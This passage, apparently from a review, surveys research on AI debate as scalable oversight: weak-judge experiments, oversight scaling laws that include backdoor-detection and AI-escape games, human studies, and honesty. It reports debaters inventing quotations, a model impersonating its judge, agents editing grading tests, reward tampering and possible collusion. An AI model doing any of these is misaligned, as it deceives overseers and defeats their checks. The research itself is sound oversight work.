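The judges also behaved differently. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem for itself. In the successful pairings, it had done so in at least 91% of the debates they reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. It isn't possible to tell which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the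 same two. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

### Checking the critic or copying it

It is unclear how much checking even the good judges did. Their scores after reading a critique came within three points of the critic's own score, which would also happen if they simply copied its verdict. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, and concludes that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping". Some of the drop must come from question difficulty, because questions that fool the critic are likely to be hard. The judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

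A judge can copy the critic without harm while the critic is trying to be right. Here the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and most of its errors were failures to object rather than invented objections. A judge that copied the trained Bob, who rarely conceded, would reject nearly every solution, including correct ones.

A commenter who had worked on adversarial debate objected that this set-up was a "scaffolded grader", a judge with a helper, rather than debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours judges who give balanced verdicts, even if they are guessing. The researchers recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of right solutions accepted plus the share of wrong ones rejected, minus 1. A judge who guesses scores zero on average, however often it says yes. Debate still beat consultancy in all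 five rows where the researchers had reported a gain.

Later rounds rarely changed the verdict in the successful pairings. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening agreed with judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling answers without training, Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend a shorter procedure of one answer, one independent critique and one verdict. This matches the 2024 study, in which one round did as well as three. DeepMind's training runs did gain from a third turn, but the findings are compatible, because an exchange that doesn't change the verdict could still affect what a model learns.

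### Letting the two models settle it

A weak judge may struggle to choose between two sophisticated arguments. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried having the strong models resolve their disagreement first:

1. Two strong models answer a question independently.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which they actually differ.
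3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this for up to five turns, or until they agree. The weak judge then reads the exchange and gives an answer.

The researchers compared this with a debate in which neither model could change its answer. They started with hard multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, and kept 620 on which exactly one of the two models was right. One pair of models was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

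| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did no better than a coin toss between the two models' answers, one of which was always right. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set.

However, the judge contributed very little to that result. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy is therefore roughly

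P(the models agree on the right answer) + P(they don't agree) × q,

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of an unresolved dispute. Since the models left so few disputes open, q hardly matters, and a poor judge does almost as well as a good one. This is why resolution helped the weakest judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude, the weakest group of judges did 6.3 points better with resolution than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate.

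A judge who always trusted the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with resolution. So the method is closer to relying on the strong models than to supervising them. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the wrong answer. GPT-4o abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 36% of its recorded decisions. The researchers also used the known answers to remove every question on which both models were wrong, where agreement between them would be most misleading.

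The result is still a reason for caution about debate, because weak judges benefited less from it than from two separate arguments when neither side could concede. The experiment gives some support to Kenton and colleagues' earlier suggestion of letting both debaters choose the same answer, at least for models that are trying to answer correctly.

### When the judge falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly supervision fails as the supervised model becomes more capable than its supervisor. They had models of varying ability play four games, each between a "guard" and an opponent trying to defeat it. In one, the guard had to find a backdoor in computer code, and in another it had to stop a simulated AI from escaping. The third was the party game Mafia, in which players look for a secret killer. The fourth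 was a debate based on the set-up in DeepMind's 2024 study, with the judge as the guard. They measured each model's general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

In debates on TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, and judges did no worse when the debaters were more capable. This suggests that more capable debaters would not necessarily mislead a judge more often.

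The researchers then considered a chain in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success over n steps is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" studies oversight in steps, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. The paper estimates the chance of success with the best number of steps for each game, when the final model is rated 400 points above the first overseer. A model with that lead wins ten out of eleven matchups in the Arena. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor detection and 9.4% for the escape game. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

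Debate leads the other games mostly because of how they are scored. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. At a gap of 400 points, the judge was less than two percentage points better than chance. This is a rough estimate, since it is extrapolated from fitted lines and Arena ratings partly measure what voters like, but it does not suggest that debate alone would let a weak judge supervise a much stronger model.

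### People who changed their minds

All the judges in these experiments were language models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with people. They recruited participants online and kept responses from 507 of them across five versions of the experiment. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a hidden text to quote from.

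Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether people have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers made sure that about half of each group held the false belief. Participants then chose between two more specific claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. The second claim fits the false belief. After reading a three-round debate over the two claims, participants chose again. Each person judged only one debate, and the debaters did not know what the person believed. A second group instead questioned a consultant that argued for one claim, which was as likely to be false as true.

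| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate: true general belief | 62% | 70% |
| Debate: false general belief | 20% | 44% |
| Debate: all 92 people | 41% | 58% |
| Consultancy: true general belief | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy: false general belief | 38% | 34% |
| Consultancy: all 80 people | 51% | 49% |

After the debates, 19 people had switched from the wrong claim to the right one and four had switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 had switched to the right claim and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028).

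The final accuracy of 58% is not impressive, though. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points, so participants could have been guessing. They started below 50% because each false claim was written to appeal to people with the false general belief, and much of the gain came from weakening that belief. People with that belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate. The researchers wrote the claims themselves and had no experts check them.

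Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy. The majority answer among three people who had read the same debate was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

The AI judges were not a fair comparison with people, because they already knew much more about these questions, even though they were weaker than the debaters. The five larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything. Debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

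Carro and colleagues imitated people with mistaken beliefs by instructing models to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while people with the same belief had improved from 20% to 44%. Some other models improved, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 4% to 20%. The researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave good reasons, and they acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

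The human study in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gives a more favourable picture of AI judges. Its 68 participants, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views about Covid, judged factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o debated the claims using reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies in which the AI argued for an assigned side. Sceptics and non-sceptics each improved by about seven points with debate. GPT-4o scored 69.8% as a judge after the same kind of debate, almost the same as the human judges.

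GPT-4o was as accurate as the human judges but often reached different verdicts. It agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of the debates, while two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of questions even if their errors were unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The researchers then instructed GPT-4o to play each participant, with that person's age, politics and beliefs about Covid. This raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with the real person was slightly lower than before, at 66.1%.

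### Checking that makes people surer of a mistake

In both human studies, the consultant had to defend a false answer half the time. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people whose adviser gave its own answer and was usually right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then saw GPT-4's answer and were told it was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes per question checking online without AI tools.

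GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, people with the research guide were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, although their confidence rose less for those. Some participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. The guides may not have been good enough to prevent this. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

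A smaller experiment with 192 people more closely resembled debate. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have helped, but people still did no better than the model they were checking.

Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate with several rounds, and they say that little can be concluded from their results about stronger methods. Their argument about baselines also applies to other studies. A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can beat both the model and an unaided person. This can look like successful oversight, but it stops working once the model knows more than the person about everything. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published method that has beaten open consultancy with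 human judges and a leading model as the consultant. The gains that Carro and colleagues measured are not a counterexample, because their consultant was assigned a side at random instead of choosing one.

Google DeepMind's safety team had been studying the same problem. In a July 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described an AI assistant that searches the web and writes a fact-checking report for human raters. The raters judge whether another model's statements are accurate, and the team compares their accuracy with and without the report. Even if the report raises average accuracy, raters may trust the assistant when it is wrong and do worse than they would have alone, or doubt it when it is right. Her team was considering remedies such as showing the evidence without a verdict or presenting arguments for different verdicts, as in a debate. She had no numerical results to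 report yet.

In 2026, researchers who had worked on this agenda at DeepMind left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit in London, with an initial $11 million in grants. For its first six months, it plans to work on better judges, which may be people, models or a combination. The founders believe people will have strengths that complement AI for many years. They point out that most research on oversight uses language models in place of human judges, partly because that makes experiments cheaper and faster.

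### What this means for the 2024 study

DeepMind's 2024 study used AI models as judges in place of people, but they may not reliably predict how human judges would behave. Models and people can be equally accurate and still give different answers to a third of the questions. They also respond differently to arguments against what they believe, although some of the evidence for this comes from models that were only told to hold a belief.

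This doesn't mean that people would have done better on the tasks where DeepMind hid nothing. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their participants lacked facts, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic flights, and a debater can supply a fact in one sentence. This makes their task similar to the hidden-text tasks, although no text was hidden. Arithmetic, logic puzzles and graduate-level science often require a judge to follow reasoning. None of the human studies tested mathematics, code or logic, so they don't show whether people would follow an argument that GPT-3.5 could not.

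The two conditions proposed by Elasky and colleagues fit the 2024 results fairly well. They would explain why debate hurt both Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged copies of itself, and the much weaker Gemma 7B. Elasky and colleagues caution that their explanation does not apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides.

The studies agree that debate helps a judge only when the arguers know something the judge doesn't and the judge can use it. They also agree that an adviser assigned to one side at random is a poor guide. When researchers tested models without further training, later rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict.

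These experiments conflict on which judges benefit from debate. Jiang and colleagues found that debate worked better than cooperation only for their stronger judges, and in Elasky and colleagues' tests the weakest judges gained least. In Carro and colleagues' tests, by contrast, people knew least but gained from debate, while most models gained little or nothing. The difference may depend on what the judges lacked, since the people mainly lacked facts, while the weakest models probably lacked the skill to check an argument. None of these experiments varied the gaps in knowledge and skill separately with the same judges.

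The findings also conflict on whether opposition helps. In one experiment, weak judges did better when the models cooperated. In the other, a critic that was free to agree helped more than a second defence of the answer. But the models in both experiments were trying to be right, so neither tested the reason for making debaters compete, which is that some models may not be.

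## Do the proofs apply to the debates that were run?

DeepMind's proofs apply only loosely to the debates that were run. They show that an honest debater can win under certain rules if the players are good enough and the judge is reliable on small questions. The experiments departed from these conditions, though the 2026 training runs came closer than the 2024 tests.

| | Proofs | 2024 tests | 2026 training |
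|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | One small question | Which of two answers is right | Whether Alice's final answer is right |
| What the judge reads | Little more than that question | The whole debate | Alice's solution and the arguments about it |
| Standard of truth | The judge's answer | An answer key | An answer key, used only to measure results |
| Debaters | Play their best strategy | Prompted | Trained on the judge's verdicts |
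| Rules | Alice splits up her claim, or the debaters question separate copies of each other | Free-form speeches | Free-form, with word limits |

### What reaches the judge

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate should narrow. Alice has written a large change to a program. Bob says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. Bob disputes one step, where the function calls a software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the one documented. A person can look up the version without understanding the program.

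DeepMind's experiments did not require the debaters to narrow the dispute like this, or the judge to rule on the point they reached. In the 2024 transcripts, the judge often read a valid objection and then decided on other grounds.

The oracle in the proofs also receives only a question, not the debaters' speeches, so a debater can't sway it by writing at length or sounding confident, although Alice still chooses how to word her sub-claims. In DeepMind's early training runs, Bob won by writing more until word limits stopped him. Those limits are a crude substitute for a rule that keeps his rhetoric away from the judge.

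The hidden-text tasks come closer to the theory in one respect, because a program checks exactly whether quotations are accurate, though the judge still has to decide what the passage proves. The 2024 debates had no equivalent check on the tasks where nothing was hidden. This may be one reason debate helped less on those tasks, though the judges also had less to learn from the debaters.

### When a wrong step doesn't settle the verdict

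The two-turn debates in the 2026 training study resemble the simplest protocol of 2023, and a solution to a competition problem is short enough to write out in full, as that protocol requires. But under the 2023 rules Alice loses if the line Bob names is wrong, even if her conclusion is right, whereas in the training study she was supposed to win if her final answer was right, whatever her reasoning.

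If Bob shows that step 12 of a 20-step solution is false, the judge's work is done under the 2023 rules. In the training study, Alice's answer may still be right despite the error, so Bob and the judge may each have to solve the problem themselves. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder than spotting a local error and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. The judge was weaker than the debaters, so it was less able to do this extra work.

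An invented example shows how this affects the measurements. Suppose that 70 of Alice's 100 solutions reach the right answer, but 20 of those 70 contain a false step. All 30 solutions with wrong answers contain one too. Bob finds every false step, and the judge recognises each one and rejects the solution. This judge makes no mistakes under the 2023 rules. By the standard of the training study, it has wrongly rejected 20 solutions, so its accuracy is 80% and its MCC is

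(50 × 30 − 0 × 20) / √(50 × 70 × 30 × 50) ≈ 0.65,

instead of 1. Alice would also lose reward for right answers with faulty reasoning, which most users would probably want.

Ruling on the reasoning instead would require a trustworthy standard for judging each step. Li and colleagues mention one large-scale effort towards this, DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

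DeepMind has so far trained debaters on mathematics, which suits the newer protocols less well because Li and colleagues' rules normally reject an argument that one false step can overturn. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters write mathematical claims as proofs that a computer can check, in a language such as Lean, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

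### A judge who makes predictable mistakes

Even if the experiments followed the protocols more closely, the judge's own errors would remain. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the debate proofs treat human judgements as defining what is correct. Asking more people, as the 2023 protocol does when people disagree, doesn't correct a shared mistake. If 70% of people make the same mistake, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that 70%.

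Even rare mistakes can undo the guarantees. With ρ = 4 and five levels, Li and colleagues' protocol may need about 4,700 debates to expose a false conclusion, and it rejects an argument after a single loss. Now suppose that people misjudge one small question in 1,000, and that these questions are spread evenly through the argument. Unless Alice can foresee the mistakes and build them into her argument, she loses about one debate in 1,000 while telling the truth. Her chance of losing at least once in 4,700 debates is

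1 − 0.999⁴⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The judge would then reject honest arguments about as often as dishonest ones. Counting losses instead of rejecting an argument after one loss would help only if honest arguments lost clearly less often than dishonest ones. Each extra level makes that harder because it lets a false conclusion survive four times as long.

People are unlikely to be this accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. This is close to what the proofs require of a person. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

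Mistakes do more damage when a debater can cause them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks work on people. They had language models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story, so this was a hidden-text task, although both debaters had instructions not to invent facts. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tricks:

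- presenting information so that an early impression would stick;
- slipping in a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two options;
- using professional-sounding jargon;
- writing at greater length.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The tricks could help the false side as well as the true one. The estimated effects of the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

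The experiment probably overstates what a debater could achieve with these tricks against a live opponent. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had already swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy. But a model that trains against a judge for thousands of rounds can look for tricks that work better than these. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

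### Proposals for a fallible judge

Theorists have known about this gap from the start. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether debate would still work if the oracle were wrong on a limited set of questions, or on questions picked at random. The limited set is the harder case, because it could include the questions that a dishonest debater would most like people to get wrong. They also asked whether debate would still work if the debaters knew only approximately what people would say.

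Hilton and Irving write in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a debate protocol can at best deliver M(H), the answer the instructions M would produce if the people H answered every small question. A separate argument is needed to show that M(H) is safe even though H makes mistakes. Instructions can handle random errors by asking several people. To handle systematic errors, the instructions themselves have to be robust, which depends on choices such as when to consult people, how to train them and whether to show them counterarguments. Hilton and Irving present their approach as a partial remedy.

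Stable arguments offer some protection against human error, but less when the errors are correlated. The argument that rests on 66 supporting papers out of 99 fails if 17 of the 66 are wrong. If people misjudged 5% of papers independently, they would be wrong about three or four of the 66, and the conclusion would survive. If 20 of the 66 used a statistical method that most people wrongly think is sound, people would misjudge all 20, and the argument would fail. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives this kind of correlated evidence as the reason that existing protocols, including debate, may fail on tasks without clear answers.

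Li and colleagues' lower bound treats human judgement as a black box, so another way forward is to drop that assumption. A result by Chen and colleagues instead assumes that the oracle's answers follow a simple algebraic formula. Such a formula ties the answers together, as two points fix a line, so a false answer in one place conflicts with true answers elsewhere. There is no obvious reason why people's opinions of contracts or medical studies would follow such a formula, but Li and colleagues think that relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way might help.

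### Whether training reached the equilibrium

Only the 2026 study trained its debaters, so it is the only one where we can ask whether they reached the good play that the theorems describe. To see how long the players kept improving, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, where each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one.

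The players seem to have stopped learning, but they may not have been playing as well as they could. When the researchers trained Bob with the true answers, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so ordinary debate training had left some of his ability unused. A theorem about best play may therefore not apply to these debates.

In theory, prover-estimator debate would let developers tell whether training has worked without an answer key. An Alice who answers nearly every question correctly can earn a known minimum reward, and one who is often wrong can't reach it against a good enough Bob, so developers could judge success by her average reward. DeepMind's experiments show how much this depends on the judge. When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

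Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues recommend that experiments give the two debaters different roles, with one proposing a solution and the other looking for flaws, as the 2026 study did. They also recommend having the debaters state how sure they are. For example, both models could read an argument step by step and estimate the probability that each step is true, and the experimenter could compare their estimates. DeepMind's debaters argued in prose and gave no probabilities.

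The third recommendation is to update Bob more often than Alice, but DeepMind trained the two roles about equally. The equal split might explain some of the early plateau, though nobody has tested this.

### Attempts to run the formal protocols

The most direct test of a formal protocol is Guan and Hou's prover-estimator game, in which training did not produce the play that the theory predicts. Part of the reason may be that the reward for honesty is so small that chance can easily outweigh it. Guan and Hou published in June 2026, a month before the corrected theorem appeared, so they presumably used the version with the error. Their result suggests that a proof is not enough to make training work, but it is too early to say that no version of the game can be trained.

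Other experiments test relatives of these protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, compare several ways for a verifier to question more powerful, untrusted models, and try them on a toy problem about graphs and on checking computer code. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, one model questions another about its answers to graduate-level science questions and other very hard questions. For some pairs of models but not others, answers that survived the questioning without revision were more accurate than the rest. In two further tests, the questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model was told to defend. Neither project has a debater choose which part of a broken-down argument a person should check.

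No published experiment appears to have had language models debate under the cross-examination rules of 2023 or the random-checking rules of October 2026. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed as an open question whether debates between real models need as little of the judge's attention as the theory predicts.

The 2023 rules would be fairly easy to try on DeepMind's mathematics problems. Alice would number her steps, and Bob would pick one. The judge would see only that step and the earlier results it relies on, and its verdict on the step would decide the debate. Training would then reward sound reasoning, and researchers could still use the final answers to measure progress. One reason for caution is that Alice became less accurate in the 2026 study when she had to write in short numbered steps. But she was training alone, with no Bob to tell the judge which step to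 check.

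## Does a correct verdict mean the model is honest?

A correct verdict shows that the judge reached the right answer, but not that the model gave the right answer or said what it believed. Debate researchers often use "honest" loosely for all three. In proofs about debate, a debater is honest if it follows a prescribed strategy, while UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers.

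Suppose a company asks a model whether a software patch closes a security hole. In fact the hole is still open. The model answers, a critic responds, and a judge decides. Any one of the three things can go right while the other two go wrong:

| What happens | Verdict correct? | Answer correct? | Model honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds a test that the patch fails, hides it and says the hole is closed. The critic shows the judge the test. | Yes | No | No |
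| The model thinks the hole is closed but says it is open, because this judge rewards caution. The critic persuades the judge that it is closed. | No | Yes | No |
| The model overlooks the failing test and says the hole is closed. The critic overlooks it too, and the judge agrees. | No | No | Yes |

### What the experiments measured

DeepMind's 2024 and 2026 studies did not test whether a model said what it believed. The main 2024 comparisons measured only verdicts, and the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the arguments didn't show what the debaters believed. The open-role comparisons also used the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly, which is a rough guide to its beliefs. In the 2026 training experiments, Alice's accuracy measured whether she answered correctly, and the MCC measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth.

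Such a test would be hard to design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts a model as knowing something if a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, could detect it, even if the model can't put it into words. Researchers can train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false, but nobody knows whether these probes still work on questions too hard for people to label. Another method needs no labels and looks for an internal signal that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. But arbitrary signals also meet this condition, and the probes tended to pick up whatever stood out most in the data instead of the truth.

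Training can also change a model's beliefs. The same paper describes a hypothetical AI trader that earns reward for making money and loses reward when someone catches it trading on inside information. Training might teach the trader to lie about its trades, or it might favour a version that sincerely believes the trades were legitimate, and so is honest but just as harmful.

### When honesty pays

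Accurate verdicts do give a model some reason to say what it believes. Suppose Alice is choosing between two answers, one of which is right, and thinks that X is right with probability q. The judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Her expected reward is

- qa + (1 − q)b if she answers X;
- (1 − q)a + qb if she answers Y.

As long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, Alice does best by giving the answer she thinks more likely to be right. Suppose she is 80% confident in one of two answers, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. She can then expect the judge to accept the answer she believes with probability 0.80 and the other with probability 0.50. In general, the difference is (2q − 1)(a − b), where q is her confidence in the answer she believes, and a and b are the rates at which the judge accepts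 right and wrong answers.

This assumes that Alice can't predict which questions the judge will get wrong. If she knows the judge will accept a popular misconception 70% of the time but the truth only 50% of the time, she does better by repeating the misconception. Bob's job is to prevent this by explaining the mistake to the judge. So debate can encourage honesty to the extent that the judge's remaining errors are hard for Alice to predict.

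Honesty includes admitting doubt, and DeepMind's training set-up discouraged that. Kenton and colleagues required Alice to end with a final answer in a fixed format and gave her a negative reward if she left it out, while a wrong answer that the judge rejected earned zero. A model with no idea of the answer therefore did better by guessing than by declining to answer. Guessing makes sense for competition problems, which always have an answer, but it would be a bad habit to teach a model that people consult about medicine or law.

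### What DeepMind wants from debate

In the blog post about their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues present debate primarily as a way to prevent misalignment that a model picks up from supervision mistakes, rather than as a way to teach honesty. For example, a coding agent might discover that it can edit the tests used to grade its work. If editing them earns a higher reward, training reinforces it. If this happens often enough, the agent may learn a general habit of acting as though the ends justify the means. A debate opponent could point out the edited tests before the judge rewards the agent.

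There is some evidence that bad behavior can spread in this way. Kenton and colleagues (2024) cite work by Denison and others in which models that had learned to exploit a flawed training signal in simple ways, such as flattery, went on to more serious exploits, such as altering the process that set their own reward.

DeepMind's team would still consider including datasets designed to improve honesty or discourage scheming in debate training, but they don't see these as its main benefit. They expect people to write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules, while AI judges score individual answers.

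On this account, honesty is mostly a by-product. A model that is never rewarded for misleading its judge has less reason to become misleading in general. The 2026 experiments support the first part of this argument, since debate reduced how often the judge rewarded mistakes. They did not test whether the debate-trained model deceives or flatters people less than the model trained alone, which Kenton and colleagues leave to future work. That comparison would be fairly simple, because DeepMind has already trained models both ways.

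### Can a process with a liar in it teach honesty?

DeepMind's rules let Bob lie and reward him when it works. An obvious objection is that such a process can't make a model honest.

Kenton and colleagues reply that Bob's conduct matters only because it affects Alice's first answer. Flawed solutions are easier to attack, so Alice does best by giving a correct one, even if Bob is an unscrupulous critic.

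This reply is convincing about correct answers but less so about honesty, because the same model plays both Alice and Bob, and discarding Bob's text doesn't remove what the model learned from writing it. In debates with the weakened judge, the model playing Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often rewarded it for doing so. DeepMind's own reasoning about how misalignment spreads implies that supervision mistakes like these could generalise.

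The model kept the two roles apart to some degree. When Alice trained alone, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. She didn't do this when training against Bob, even though Bob was bluffing. Perhaps the model learned that fabrication is rewarded only when it plays the critic. Nobody has tested whether the habit carries over when the model later writes code or answers questions. Training Alice and Bob as separate models would avoid the problem but double the memory needed for training.

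DeepMind compares Bob to a defence attorney, but Bob went further than an attorney may. An attorney can argue one side of a case but generally can't invent evidence. Kenton and colleagues concede that Bob fell short of their ideal, and that he often used capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw. Rules could allow one-sided argument and still forbid made-up evidence. For instance, a program could check Bob's quotations against Alice's solution, as one did with quotations from the hidden texts in 2024. False claims about the mathematics would be harder to catch.

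### Liars who had learned not to lie

Earlier honesty training may have skewed the 2024 results by making the debaters worse at arguing for false answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful, which would presumably argue for false answers more readily.

For example, suppose a model's Elo rating is 150 points higher when it defends the truth, so the judge is right about 67% of the time when two copies of it debate. If 100 of those points come from the model's reluctance to lie, the gap would be only 50 points for a model willing to lie, and the judge would be right about 56% of the time. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, so the judges' accuracy in 2024 may overstate how well they would do against a debater that lies freely.

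Debate is supposed to make models honest, but an experiment can't show that it does if the models were already trained to be honest. This confound is more serious for claims about honesty than for claims about accuracy. In a 2026 test, DeepMind prompted Alice to give wrong answers, but this is only a weak substitute for starting with a dishonest model.

### Debaters on the same side

Debate gives the judge useful information only if both debaters try to win. Two misaligned debaters could instead cooperate to fool the judge, for example if one noticed a hidden flaw in the other's code but raised only a trivial complaint. Kenton and colleagues plan to avoid this by starting debate training with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and training them in a way that "locally precludes collusion".

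The rewards of the two debaters, Alice and Bob, always add up to one. If Bob holds back an objection that would have lowered Alice's reward by 0.3, he loses 0.3 himself, and training makes him less likely to hold back next time. Any small step towards cooperation therefore lowers one debater's reward. The pressure to compete remains even though one model plays both roles, because training reinforces each role's responses according to that role's own reward. If the model cared about its combined reward, it would be indifferent between competing and cooperating, since the total is always one.

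This argument works only if the model doesn't already have a reason to deceive its developers. A model that did might accept lower rewards to protect a flaw, or avoid trying arguments that it didn't want training to reinforce. So the team suggests training models by debate first, then running full debates on some of the models' work after release to catch bad behaviour, rather than simply setting two suspect models against each other as a safeguard.

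An AI judge could collude too, by choosing not to penalise a model's bad behaviour. DeepMind researchers propose in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* to use the previous generation of models, which developers have already aligned, as the judge. Of course, a flaw in one generation could then pass to the next. The paper therefore adds other safeguards:

- Developers can check whether the judge has the situational awareness and strategic reasoning that collusion requires.
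- They can slip artificial examples of bad behaviour into its work and see whether it objects. A colluding judge has to stay silent reliably, because one that objects even half the time would probably still train the behaviour away.
- They can paraphrase the model's output and remove irrelevant details before the judge reads it, which makes it harder for the two models to exchange signals.

### Truths that nobody can argue for

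Even when the debaters are honest, a judge can reward only what it can recognise. Suppose Alice is a model that has seen the results of thousands of experiments. She might correctly predict that a proposed experiment will fail without being able to say why. An opponent who offers three sensible reasons to expect success would probably win. After enough such defeats, Alice would do better to predict success, even though she believes the experiment will fail. The algebra above gives the same result, because she can foresee that the judge will reject what she believes.

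UK AISI consider this especially likely in AI research, where people often struggle to justify their taste in projects step by step. They are more worried about the reverse, where a debater makes a false claim look well supported. For example, a debater could use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a person who checks only one small part wouldn't notice. Cross-examination can catch this, but the prover-estimator protocol that the sketch relies on doesn't include it.

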